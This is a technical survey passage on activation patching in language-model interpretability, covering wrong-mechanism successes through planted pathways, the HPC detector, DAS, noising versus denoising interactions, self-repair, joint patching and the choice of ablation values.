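AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success has a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes lie at distances 2 and 5 from natural activations, and three genuine successes lie at 3, 4 and 6. The wrong-mechanism success is further away in only two of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33, and treating the more distant patches as suspect would be less accurate than guessing.

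Liu and Chen found this pattern on the gender task, where nearest-neighbour distance and distance from a local principal-component plane scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and pathway family. On subject-verb agreement, the scores were 0.20 to 0.47 in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.47 to 0.62 in the two Pythia models.

Mahalanobis distance sometimes did better, but not consistently. Grant and colleagues test the off-manifold part of a patch with Algorithm 1, which scored from 0.23 to 0.87. On in-range pathways, it scored below 0.5 in six of the eight combinations of model and task.

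If we treated closeness to natural activations as the warning sign, a score of 0.21 would become 0.79. But closeness would be a poor guide on agreement in the Pythia models, where the scores are near 0.5. It would also mislead in tests that include failed interventions, where nearest-neighbour and local-plane distances scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at identifying pathway-dominated interventions. Many failures are probably easy to classify because the patch moved the activation too little to trigger a pathway. A distance measure can therefore look useful when tested on all patches and still fail on the successful ones, which are the ones researchers draw conclusions from.

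Liu and Chen suggest that when a pathway pushes towards the intended answer, a small, typical-looking change is enough to change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. If so, the result depends partly on how strong they made the pathways. With a lower gain, a wrong-mechanism success would need more overshoot and might be easier to detect by its distance from natural activations. They fixed the gain in advance and did not report how the scores change with it. The experiment still shows that a patched activation can be close to natural ones yet still work through the wrong mechanism, but the size of the reversal may not carry over to pathways that arise in training.

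### Removing the unusual activity in later layers

Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) examines the layers after the patch. It doesn't need to know where a pathway is, or whether there is one:

1. Run the patched model and record its answer and the margin in favour of that answer.
2. Take natural runs with the same answer and find the range of each later MLP neuron at the final token.
3. Repeat the patched run, but clamp those neurons, which means moving any value outside its range back to the nearest limit.
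4. Subtract the new margin from the original one and divide by the median margin of the natural runs.

A score of 1 means that removing the out-of-range activity cost as much margin as a typical natural run has.

We can apply this test to the mean-difference example from Grant and colleagues, in which two patches turned class B into class A. The natural class A scores are 0.25 and 0.5, so their median is 0.375. In case 1, clamping unit 3 to its natural value of 0 removes the whole score of 0.5, so HPC is 0.5/0.375, or about 1.3. In case 2, all three units are already within their natural class A ranges, so clamping changes nothing and HPC is 0. The test distinguishes the two patches, whereas projecting the patched vector onto the natural class A set did not.

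HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in all four models at identifying wrong-mechanism successes on unit-visible pathways. Measuring how unusual the later activations were, without clamping them, gave lower scores of 0.57 to 0.94. A later neuron can have an unusual value without affecting the answer, and only the clamped run shows how much the answer depended on it.

Liu and Chen also tried a narrower version that switches off only neurons that are never active on natural prompts. It failed on hijack and distributed pathways, scoring 0.51 to 0.77. This is relevant to Makelov and colleagues' idea of a dormant direction, because a pathway can be dormant even if all its neurons are active on natural prompts.

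Clamping also fails on in-range pathways. Suppose two neurons each vary between 0 and 1 on natural prompts but are never both above 0.5, and a later unit responds only when both are high. A patch that sets both to 0.9 activates the later unit, and clamping changes nothing unless that unit is an MLP neuron whose own range the test checks. On in-range pathways in the benchmark, HPC scored 0.59 to 0.70 in the Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.54 on gender in GPT-2 small, and 0.39 on gender in Qwen2.5-7B. The one exception was agreement in GPT-2 small, where it scored 0.94.

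The researchers got better results when they replaced the ranges with a projection onto nearby natural activations, which takes combinations of neurons into account. Scores on in-range pathways rose to 0.83–0.85 in Pythia-1.4B, 0.73–0.75 in Pythia-6.9B and 0.85 on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task, scores were still only 0.57 in GPT-2 small and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B, though the latter figure is less certain because few patches succeeded there.

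These scores are all averages over configurations. When the researchers ranked successes within each configuration and pooled the ranks, HPC scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on unit-visible pathways in GPT-2 small's gender task. Part of the drop may come from the pooling. For example, two configurations might have equally many successes, with 90% using the wrong mechanism in one and 10% in the other. Even a detector that ranked the successes in each configuration perfectly would score only 0.68 on the pooled ranks, because successes with middling ranks would use the wrong mechanism in the first configuration but be genuine in the second.

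The numbers also vary between computers. When one GPT-2 small configuration was repeated on different hardware, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and HPC's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. But the local-plane distance scored much lower than HPC in both runs, at 0.32 and then 0.26.

### DAS prefers a planted pathway when it is easier to use

Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways, to test whether gradient descent would find the model's own mechanism or the planted one. They also tested restricted DAS, which excludes the direction that DAS found in the original model and the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. The table shows the share of successes that were pathway-dominated, with the range across the three unit-visible families.

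| Model | Gender, ordinary DAS | Gender, restricted DAS | Agreement, ordinary DAS | Agreement, restricted DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 100% | 0.2–7% | 45–80% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 76–89% | 17–26% | 20–25% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 92–98% | 46–47% | 50–51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | About 100% | 47–76% | About 100% |

On the gender task, between 81% and 100% of ordinary DAS's successes went through the planted pathways. The result on the agreement task was weaker and varied much more between models. The researchers explain the low shares in GPT-2 small by the strength of the natural signal for agreement, which makes the pathways less useful to DAS. The larger models had higher shares, but with only four models from three families, it is hard to say whether size is the cause.

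A researcher choosing by success rate would have picked the wrong direction. In GPT-2 small, the direction that DAS learned on the original model succeeded in 39–47% of gender cases when applied with unit-visible pathways present. Training DAS with the pathways present raised the success rate to 87–91%, but nearly all of those successes were pathway-dominated.

Even directions learned on the original models sometimes triggered planted pathways, because the researchers applied them with overshoot. On the gender task in the Pythia models, this happened in 39% to 63% of the successful patches that used these directions. So a pathway can affect the result even if it played no part in the search for the direction.

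DAS used in-range pathways much less. These pathways dominated 6% to 25% of its successes on gender and 7% to 38% on agreement. So the pathways that HPC detects worst were also harder for gradient descent to exploit, at least in the form Liu and Chen gave them.

Restricted DAS is closer to the experiment in which Makelov and colleagues searched an MLP layer that probably played no real part in the task. Even with most of the natural signal excluded, it succeeded on 8% to 26% of gender examples through unit-visible pathways or what remained of that signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, only six or seven of the 24 configurations for each family produced any such successes. On agreement, restricted DAS succeeded more often in the Pythia models, but many of its successes didn't depend on a planted pathway. The natural signal for agreement seems to extend beyond the 32 excluded directions.

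A training penalty on unnatural activations in later layers sharply reduced ordinary DAS's use of the pathways in GPT-2 small. Without such a penalty, high interchange intervention accuracy is poor evidence about the natural mechanism whenever an easier pathway is available. The experiment cannot show how often ordinary models have such a pathway, because the researchers added these themselves.

### Few warning signs in unmodified models

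Liu and Chen looked for naturally occurring cases by running HPC on the same four models with nothing planted. They added indirect object identification as a third task in every model except Pythia-1.4B. They counted a success as suspicious if its HPC was above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural margin.

Suspicious cases were very rare among standard interventions. None of the successful full patches met the criterion in any model or task. For mean-difference patches the highest rate was 0.2%, and for ordinary DAS it was 0.8%, on the gender task in GPT-2 small. Distance at the patched site again correlated only weakly with HPC, with averages between −0.15 and 0.21.

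They also repeated restricted DAS, excluding fewer of the main directions of variation so that it would succeed more often.

| Model and task | Main directions excluded | Average success rate | Successes | Suspicious successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 1 | 30.4% | 780 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 1 | 32.7% | 841 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B, indirect object identification | 1 | 23.8% | 611 | 0 |
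| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 1 | 2.8% | 71 | 10 (14%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 1 | 6.0% | 154 | 49 (32%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 4 | 6.0% | 155 | 47 (30%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 32 | 2.1% | 55 | 2 (4%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, indirect object identification | 1 | 8.0% | 206 | 0 |

In Pythia-6.9B, DAS with the main directions excluded often succeeded without any sign of a hidden pathway. The genuine signal probably extends beyond those directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect of a distributed representation. Success outside the main directions is therefore not in itself a reason to suspect a hidden pathway.

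Qwen2.5-7B is the exception. With one or four directions excluded, about 30% of its restricted-DAS successes on agreement were suspicious, and some had HPC scores of about 6. These suspicious successes, and those on gender, all occurred at the last token in layer 20. At that site, full patches and mean-difference patches produced no suspicious successes, and ordinary DAS produced two out of 808.

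None of these cases was suspicious under the version of HPC that switches off only inactive neurons, so they involve neurons that natural prompts also activate, but less strongly or in a different direction. The patched activations were also 2.5 to 7 times further from the local natural plane than those from full patches at the same site. Greater distance therefore accompanied the warning sign here, unlike in the planted gender experiments.

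Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because nobody knows what mechanism produced them. HPC can overstate the role of out-of-range activity if later layers respond to the clamping. The two figures near 30% come from the same sites and random seeds, so neither independently confirms the other. Still, these are the study's best candidates for wrong-mechanism successes in an ordinary model, and a researcher would need to investigate them before using them as evidence about agreement.

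### What the low rate rules out

A low rate of suspicious successes is informative only if HPC can detect hidden pathways when they are present. As a positive control, the researchers applied the same cut-off to wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. The cut-off flagged 80% to 94% of the successes that used unit-visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways.

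If 1% of successes in an unmodified model relied on unit-visible pathways, the check would therefore flag about 0.8% to 0.9% of all successes. The highest share flagged for standard interventions was 0.8%, so such pathways are probably rare in these experiments. But the check would also flag about 0.8% of all successes if 30% relied on in-range pathways and it caught 2.6% of those. For several models and tasks, the check caught none of the in-range cases, so even finding no flagged successes is almost no evidence of how common they are.

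The control also makes the check look more sensitive to natural pathways than it is. In the two largest models, the researchers examined only every second MLP layer after the site but always included the layer with the planted pathway, whereas a natural pathway could be in a layer they skipped. They also clamped neurons only at the last token and did not clamp attention.

Wu and colleagues described the evidence for illusions in real language models as not strong. The low rate supports them where the check is sensitive, since full patches and ordinary DAS in the residual stream seldom succeeded by driving single MLP neurons out of range. It is weaker evidence against unnatural pathways that keep each neuron in range. They argue that concepts are spread over many neurons, so the natural mechanism may itself depend on combinations that a neuron-by-neuron test cannot assess.

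The low rate is little evidence against Makelov and colleagues' prediction, which was about illusory directions inside MLP layers. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to such directions. To test the prediction, someone would have to search for directions inside many MLP layers.

Even then, HPC might not detect the best-known example. The illusory patch in layer 8 of GPT-2 small gave the Name Mover Heads a kind of signal they normally read, so they could respond much as they do when the names really are in the other order. The unnatural step happens at the patched layer, and everything after it may look normal. Liu and Chen define harm in terms of later computation that does not occur in natural runs with the same output, so this patch might not count as harmful.

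The study confirms Grant and colleagues' claim that divergence and harm do not always occur together, since successful patches close to natural activations often used the wrong mechanism. It also weakens the case for judging harm from the patched activation alone.

### Effects that run through attention

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, looked for a different warning sign in unmodified models by comparing the effect of a learned direction with that of copying the whole residual stream vector at the same site. Copying the whole vector involves no training, so optimisation cannot inflate its effect.

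One direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector that contains it. Let Δ be the difference between the source and target vectors, and let w describe how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. If the changes are small, then approximately:

- copying the whole vector changes the output by w · Δ
- patching along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (w · d)(d · Δ)

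For perpendicular directions that together span the space, the separate effects add up to the effect of the whole vector. A single direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others have a combined effect in the opposite direction. Suppose the source and base activations differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the output weights are w = (1, 1). Copying the whole vector changes the output by 1, but patching along the best single direction, halfway between Δ and w, changes it by 1.207. If w is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole vector has no effect, while patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by 0.5. That direction combines a disconnected direction, (1, 0), with a dormant one, (0, 1). Makelov and colleagues' illusion is therefore one end of a range of cases in which a learned direction partly uses the natural signal and partly adds to it.

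Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region, across 78 tasks and six models with up to a billion parameters. Patching the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole vector in 16,489 of them, or about 90%. In one example, they patched the verb at layer 10 while Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review. Copying the whole vector produced 9% of the change that came from replacing the entire review, whereas patching the DAS direction produced 86%.

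They then looked for sites where patching a learned direction works but patching the whole vector does not. To test the whole vector more fairly, they also measured how much patching it added when they patched one other region of the sentence at the same time. The whole vector still had no significant positive effect at 4,630 of the sites. At 4,300 of these (93%), DAS had a significant positive effect that was also significantly larger than the whole vector's. So an optimiser can nearly always find a direction that affects the output, even where the model's own activations carry no detectable signal to it.

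Most of these effects ran through attention. A patch can change how much attention the last token pays to the patched position, even when copying the whole vector would not. When the researchers held all later attention weights at their original values, the total DAS effect at the 4,300 sites fell by 75%. The total effect of copying whole vectors, measured across all sites, fell by only 10%. DAS therefore often relied on changes in attention weights that ordinary patches hardly used, and Liu and Chen's check could easily miss these changes because HPC clamps only MLP neurons.

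The two studies are compatible because most of these effects are small. The median was 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input, and nine in ten were below 43%. If the two original runs favour their own answers equally strongly, a patch has to produce more than 50% of that effect to reverse the preference. Most of these patches would therefore not have counted as successes for Liu and Chen. They could still mislead a researcher who used effect size to decide which parts of a model carry a concept.

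Even if patching the whole vector has no effect, the model may still use that site. The comparison covers at most one other region at a time, so it could miss a mechanism that needs three regions. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether an effect that appears only with a learned direction is an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues would say, evidence of latent causal structure.

The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated with independent checks in GPT-2 small also had a larger effect than the whole vector, so a larger effect does not prove that a direction is wrong. In the three-unit network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole vector, so comparing effect sizes would not expose it.

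## Whether an effect measured with one patch holds when other parts change

Even when a patched head's output is natural, its effect may depend on the rest of the run, which comes from a different prompt. Researchers who rank heads by their measured effects, or use those effects to predict what happens when several heads change, assume that each effect stays about the same in other states of the model.

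### Four runs

Vaidyanathan and colleagues test this assumption with four runs. In the notation used earlier, these are the clean and corrupted runs, Y(a) and Y(a′), and the two patched runs, Y(a′, M(a)) for denoising and Y(a, M(a′)) for noising. The interaction is:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

The interaction equals the noising effect minus the denoising effect. Both effects measure the difference between using component M's clean output and using its corrupted one, with everything else clean for noising and corrupted for denoising. If the interaction is 0, M contributes the same amount in both settings.

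| Case | Y(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′) | Noising effect | Denoising effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| OR | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Addition | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the AND case, the output needs both the component and the rest of the model to be clean, so corrupting either one has an effect of 4, even though the total effect is only 4. In the OR case, it is enough for one of them to be clean, so corrupting only one has no effect. None of these effects is a measurement error, but we can treat the effect as the component's share of the total only in the third case.

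This is why Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, because breaking any of them breaks the answer. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head doesn't recover the answer while "Peace" is still corrupted, but restoring the neuron does, because its clean value already reflects everything before it. Chains of components tend to behave like the AND case, and parallel components that do the same job tend to behave like the OR case.

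*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds the third case, which it calls an "ADDER gate". It attributes incomplete circuits to OR gates, which standard searches only partly detect, and proposes combining noising with denoising to recover them.

### When the two directions disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction is at most the product of three quantities:

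- how far the component's output moves between the two prompts
- how far everything that bypasses the component moves
- the greatest curvature of the later computation in the region between the four runs

Curvature measures how much the output's sensitivity to the residual stream changes as the residual stream moves. If the later layers act linearly over that region, the curvature is 0 and there is no interaction, however far apart the prompts are.

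Suppose the component writes a number p, the rest of the model writes q, and the output is pq. Both numbers are 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run. The output is then 4 when both numbers take their clean values and 0 in the other three combinations, which is the AND case. Each number changes by 2 and the curvature is 1, so the limit is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, which equals the interaction. Halving both differences cuts the interaction to a quarter, whereas an effect in a linear model would only halve. Closer prompts therefore tend to shrink interactions faster than they shrink ordinary effects.

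The interaction does not measure how unnatural the mixed runs are. The three-unit network discussed earlier is linear, so the interaction is 0 even for its illusory patch, which works through a hidden pathway. Noising and denoising can therefore give exactly the same effect even when the patch works through a mechanism that the model does not use.

To see how much interactions matter, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by its average noising effect and again by its average denoising effect. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

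| Task | Model | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | New names, none repeated | 0.509 |
| Completing a range of years | GPT-2 small | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
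| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 medium | New names, none repeated | 0.15 |
| Completing a range of years | GPT-2 XL | The first year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

The two directions agree closely when the prompts are similar, as the proof would suggest. In indirect object identification, they disagree about the heads that matter. A low rank correlation alone would not show this, because it gives every head equal weight, including the many that hardly affect the answer. Using more similar prompts only partly solves the problem, because they can hide heads that less similar prompts reveal.

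Compiled test models can make the problem look smaller than it is. Tracr compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, which is useful for testing circuit-discovery methods because researchers know the true circuit in advance. But it stores each program variable in its own set of directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually just add up. In 99 of the 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench benchmark, the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half the cases where a patch changed the output. A method could therefore do well on these models without being able to handle the interactions in a trained one.

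### The heads that each ranking misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied GPT-2 small more closely, using 1,000 pairs of indirect object prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair used new names, none of them repeated. The table gives the effects on the logit difference for seven heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of all 144 heads.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
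|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) | 0.54 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.36 |

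A researcher who used only noising would rank head 9.6 third from the bottom, among the most harmful heads, because corrupting it raises the logit difference by 0.47. Yet this head copies the right name into the output. In the same ranking, four backup heads that behave like Name Movers fall from places between 4th and 12th to places between 15th and 128th.

Denoising has the opposite weakness. Nine heads help to detect the repeated name or pass on information about it. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26 (the published circuit has 26 heads), but denoising ranks only head 5.5 that high. Denoising also puts head 8.6 in 133rd place, although corrupting that head does more damage than corrupting any other. The corrupted prompt probably explains much of this. A clean signal from head 8.6 can steer the Name Movers away from a particular name, but the corrupted prompt gives them different names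 to copy, and those do not count towards "Mary" minus "John".

These are averages, and for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports a similar problem when the outputs of ten attention heads in GPT-2 are replaced with average outputs. Three of the heads, including head 9.9, had almost no effect alone but contributed substantially in pairs.

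Effects can also change when researchers patch large groups. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with their corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but doing this to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted. No single number describes the contribution of these heads, because they help the model when the circuit is intact and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted.

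### Backup heads and self-repair

Some of these interactions occur because later components compensate for a missing one. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that mattered little until the researchers disabled the Name Mover heads. Mueller compares this to preemption in philosophy. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it just before Billy's would have. The bottle would still break if either throw were stopped, so testing each rock separately would suggest that neither mattered.

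With preemption, researchers can disable the components they already know and see what takes over. The search is harder when two sufficient causes act at the same time, because removing only one has no visible effect. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated such simultaneous causes in a large language model, and that the effects of similar components often add together. He recommends both suppressing a component where it is active and activating it where it is not.

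*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how far the joint effect of ablating a group of heads in GPT-2 small differs from the sum of their separate effects. The group was the Name Movers and their backups, eleven heads in all. Ablating them one at a time lowered the score for the right name by a total of 0.67, while ablating them together lowered it by 1.30. For a random set of eleven heads, the sum roughly matched the joint effect. Adding separate effects may therefore be reasonable for most groups of heads but fail for heads that perform the same function.

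Compensation might be a mechanism the model uses on real prompts or a side effect of the unusual state the intervention creates. To study this, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) replaces each head's output with one from unrelated text and measures two changes. The first is the change in the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. The second is the change in the logit itself. If the direct effect falls by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

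Researchers have found self-repair across several model families on ordinary text, mainly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. In some cases it more than made up for the removed head's contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the compensation for a removed head comes from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model calculates its logits. Removing a head's output often makes the residual stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks so that everything grows by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated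 that LayerNorm could make up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

They first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose. The LayerNorm result made them suspect that much self-repair is a by-product of taking the model off-distribution. But in their results LayerNorm leaves most self-repair unexplained, so the results do not show that all of it is an artefact.

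Another source is opposition that is already present in the clean run. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. The two Negative Name Movers do something like this when they suppress a name that earlier heads have promoted, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in indirect object identification to them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes much of the apparent repair in this task as opposition that the compensating heads already exert in the clean model on natural inputs.

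Other components also contribute more than before. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates this backup response from the weakening of suppression. When ten attention heads in GPT-2 XL were set to zero, the backup response accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. Compensation also appeared in Pythia-410M after some heads' weights were rounded to four bits, which damages the heads but leaves them active. So compensation can occur without replacing an output with zeros, although the rounding was deliberately poor and may also have produced unusual states.

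Because repair is incomplete, an important head usually still shows an effect. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads matter far more than the rest, so they may still be included in a circuit even if repair greatly reduces their measured effect. Repair is more likely to mislead researchers when a head is near the cut-off for inclusion, or when they need to know the size of an effect.

A negative interaction does not show which component backs up which. Four backup heads that resemble Name Movers have negative interactions, as expected if they duplicate the Name Movers' work. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the three Name Movers first, the noising effects of three of these four heads changed by no more than 0.02. The effect of head 10.2, which resembles the Name Movers less, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Another labelled backup, head 11.2, switched from lowering the logit difference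 by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. The researchers could find these dependencies only by patching heads together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and far too many larger groups to test them all.

### What patching one site at a time cannot distinguish

Kadu and colleagues ask which explanations an experiment could distinguish, given the internal states it reaches. Suppose head A writes a number a and a later head B writes a number b. Both numbers are 0 on the clean prompt, and B copies a unless someone overwrites b. One hypothesis is that the model's output is a + b, and another is that it is a + b + a(b − a).

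| What the experimenter does | State (a, b) | Output if a + b | Output if a + b + a(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Sets A to 2 and lets B recompute | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| Sets B to 3 | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Sets A to 2 and holds B at 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | −2 |
| Sets A to 2 and B to 3 | (2, 3) | 5 | 7 |

Patching A alone always gives b = a, and patching B alone always leaves a at 0. The extra term is zero in both cases, so no number of single-site patches could reveal it. Setting both heads at once, which Kadu and colleagues call joint patching, distinguishes the hypotheses.

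The runs that distinguish the two hypotheses are also the least natural. If b always equals a on real inputs, both hypotheses predict the same output for every real input. The extra term matters only for predicting what happens when a and b differ, for instance after an edit to A or B.

With more sites, more such terms can go undetected. A cubic polynomial in two numbers has 10 coefficients. If the connection between the heads is a straight line, single-site patches can determine only 7 independent combinations of those coefficients, which leaves 30% untested. With five heads there are 56 coefficients and at most 16 constraints, so at least 71.4% is untested. These figures assume a straight-line connection. If the connection is a normalisation step, only terms of degree 5 or higher can go completely undetected, and if it is a softmax, no polynomial term can.

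Kadu and colleagues studied real connections by recording pairs of attention-layer outputs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, summarising each output as a single number. In all 185 runs they kept, single-site patches could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic hypotheses. But in 171 of those runs, the term they expected to be hard to detect had a mean square over ten times greater under joint patching than under single-site patching, so its typical size was at least three times as large.

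They chose this analysis after inspecting the data. It shows how well each kind of experiment could detect an interaction, but does not show that the models contain one.

### The four-point test

To find out whether a head's effect really changes, Kadu and colleagues add the two missing runs. Let u and w be replacement outputs for heads A and B, and let 0 stand for each head's clean output. The test calculates:

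T(u, w) = [Y(u, w) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, w) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing B's output to w after A has changed, and the second is the effect of the same change when A is clean. In the example, with u = 2 and w = 3, T is (5 − 2) − (3 − 0) = 0 under the first hypothesis and (7 + 2) − (3 − 0) = 6 under the second. INT uses similar arithmetic, but it involves one component and everything else, whereas this test involves two chosen heads.

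Kadu and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover as B. They paired four S-Inhibition heads with three Name Movers on three prompts and kept 31 of the 36 cases. For each case, they tried 256 combinations of replacement outputs, some beyond the values either prompt produces.

The Name Mover's effect hardly changed. In the median case, the typical size of T (its root mean square over the 256 combinations) was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. Some combinations changed the effect more, and the largest change within each case had a median of 17.4%.

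A second, preregistered experiment used 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. For all eight templates, the typical size of T was within the experiment's two limits, which were 0.10 logits and 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect. The 1% limit was stricter but still fairly generous, because the full range was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment.

The researchers also planned to compare the S-Inhibition heads with four early heads that have no known role in the task. This comparison remains unresolved because T was more than ten times the computer's rounding noise in all 281 cases with S-Inhibition heads, but in only 111 of 268 control cases. The control heads are also in layers 0 to 3, whereas the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, so even a clear difference could have been due to depth. Because the registered plan required every criterion to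 pass, Kadu and colleagues describe the whole result as exploratory.

The result shows that later computation combines the two heads' outputs almost additively when both are fixed. It does not show that the Name Mover's effect is independent of the S-Inhibition head, because S-Inhibition heads work mainly by changing which name the Name Movers attend to, and the test blocks this route by fixing the Name Mover's output.

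An ordinary patch can have a different effect after another part changes, even when the parts combine by perfect addition. In the example where the output is a + b, setting B to 3 on the clean prompt raises the output by 3. If A is already at 2, B has recomputed to 2, so setting it to 3 raises the output by only 1. T is 0 in this example, but the patch's effect is two thirds smaller because B started from a different value.

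Vaidyanathan and colleagues let later heads recompute when they tested a neighbouring connection in the same circuit. Head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover, lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the clean run, but by only 0.62 after S-Inhibition head 8.6 is corrupted. This is consistent with the 2.62%, since the heads are different and only one of the tests includes effects that pass through recomputed heads. Still, using the clean-run measurement of head 10.7 after changing head 8.6 would overstate its effect by a factor of about two.

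Kadu and colleagues also could not replace the missing runs with a prediction from single-site data. When they fitted a cubic model to the single-site patches and used it to predict T, its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming that T was 0. The direct test needs two extra runs for each combination, which takes little compute for one pair of heads. It has to include whatever the researcher expects to change, which for most circuit explanations means letting the later head recompute.

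## Choosing the replacement value: matched prompts, noise, averages and optimised constants

The effect of a patch also depends on what the experimenter puts in the original activation's place. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that even the choice of names in a corrupted prompt can matter. Besides activations from corrupted prompts, experimenters use zeros, random noise, averages, activations from unrelated inputs and constants found by an optimiser, and these choices can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

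### What each choice assumes

- Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, on the assumption that zero is neutral. Nothing in training makes it so. If the component's natural outputs all lie far from zero, later layers receive a value they have never encountered.
- Gaussian noise usually goes into the input. The experimenter adds large random numbers to the embeddings of a few key tokens, then restores clean activations at one site after another. This assumes that noise removes information without adding anything, but the noisy vectors correspond to no token in the vocabulary.
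- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts. It removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. The component may never produce the average itself, for example if its natural outputs form two separate clusters.
- Resample ablation copies the component's output from another input, chosen at random. (Some researchers use the term for any patch between prompts.) The value is natural, but it can conflict with the rest of the run.
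- A matched counterfactual prompt shares almost all its tokens with the original and differs in one respect, such as which name it repeats. The two runs then conflict less, which also shrinks interactions between the component and the rest of the model. The experimenter has to know in advance which respect matters.
- Optimal ablation, introduced by Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses the constant that changes the model's output least, on average, over a task's prompts. Gradient descent searches for the constant, usually starting from the mean.

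Suppose a component writes a number a, which is 3 on half of the inputs and 5 on the other half. Each input's matched prompt produces the other number. The table gives the average squared change in the network's output for two ways later layers might use a.

| Replacement | Later layers output a | Later layers output (a − 4)² |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 17 | 225 |
| a plus Gaussian noise (standard deviation 1) | 1 | 7 |
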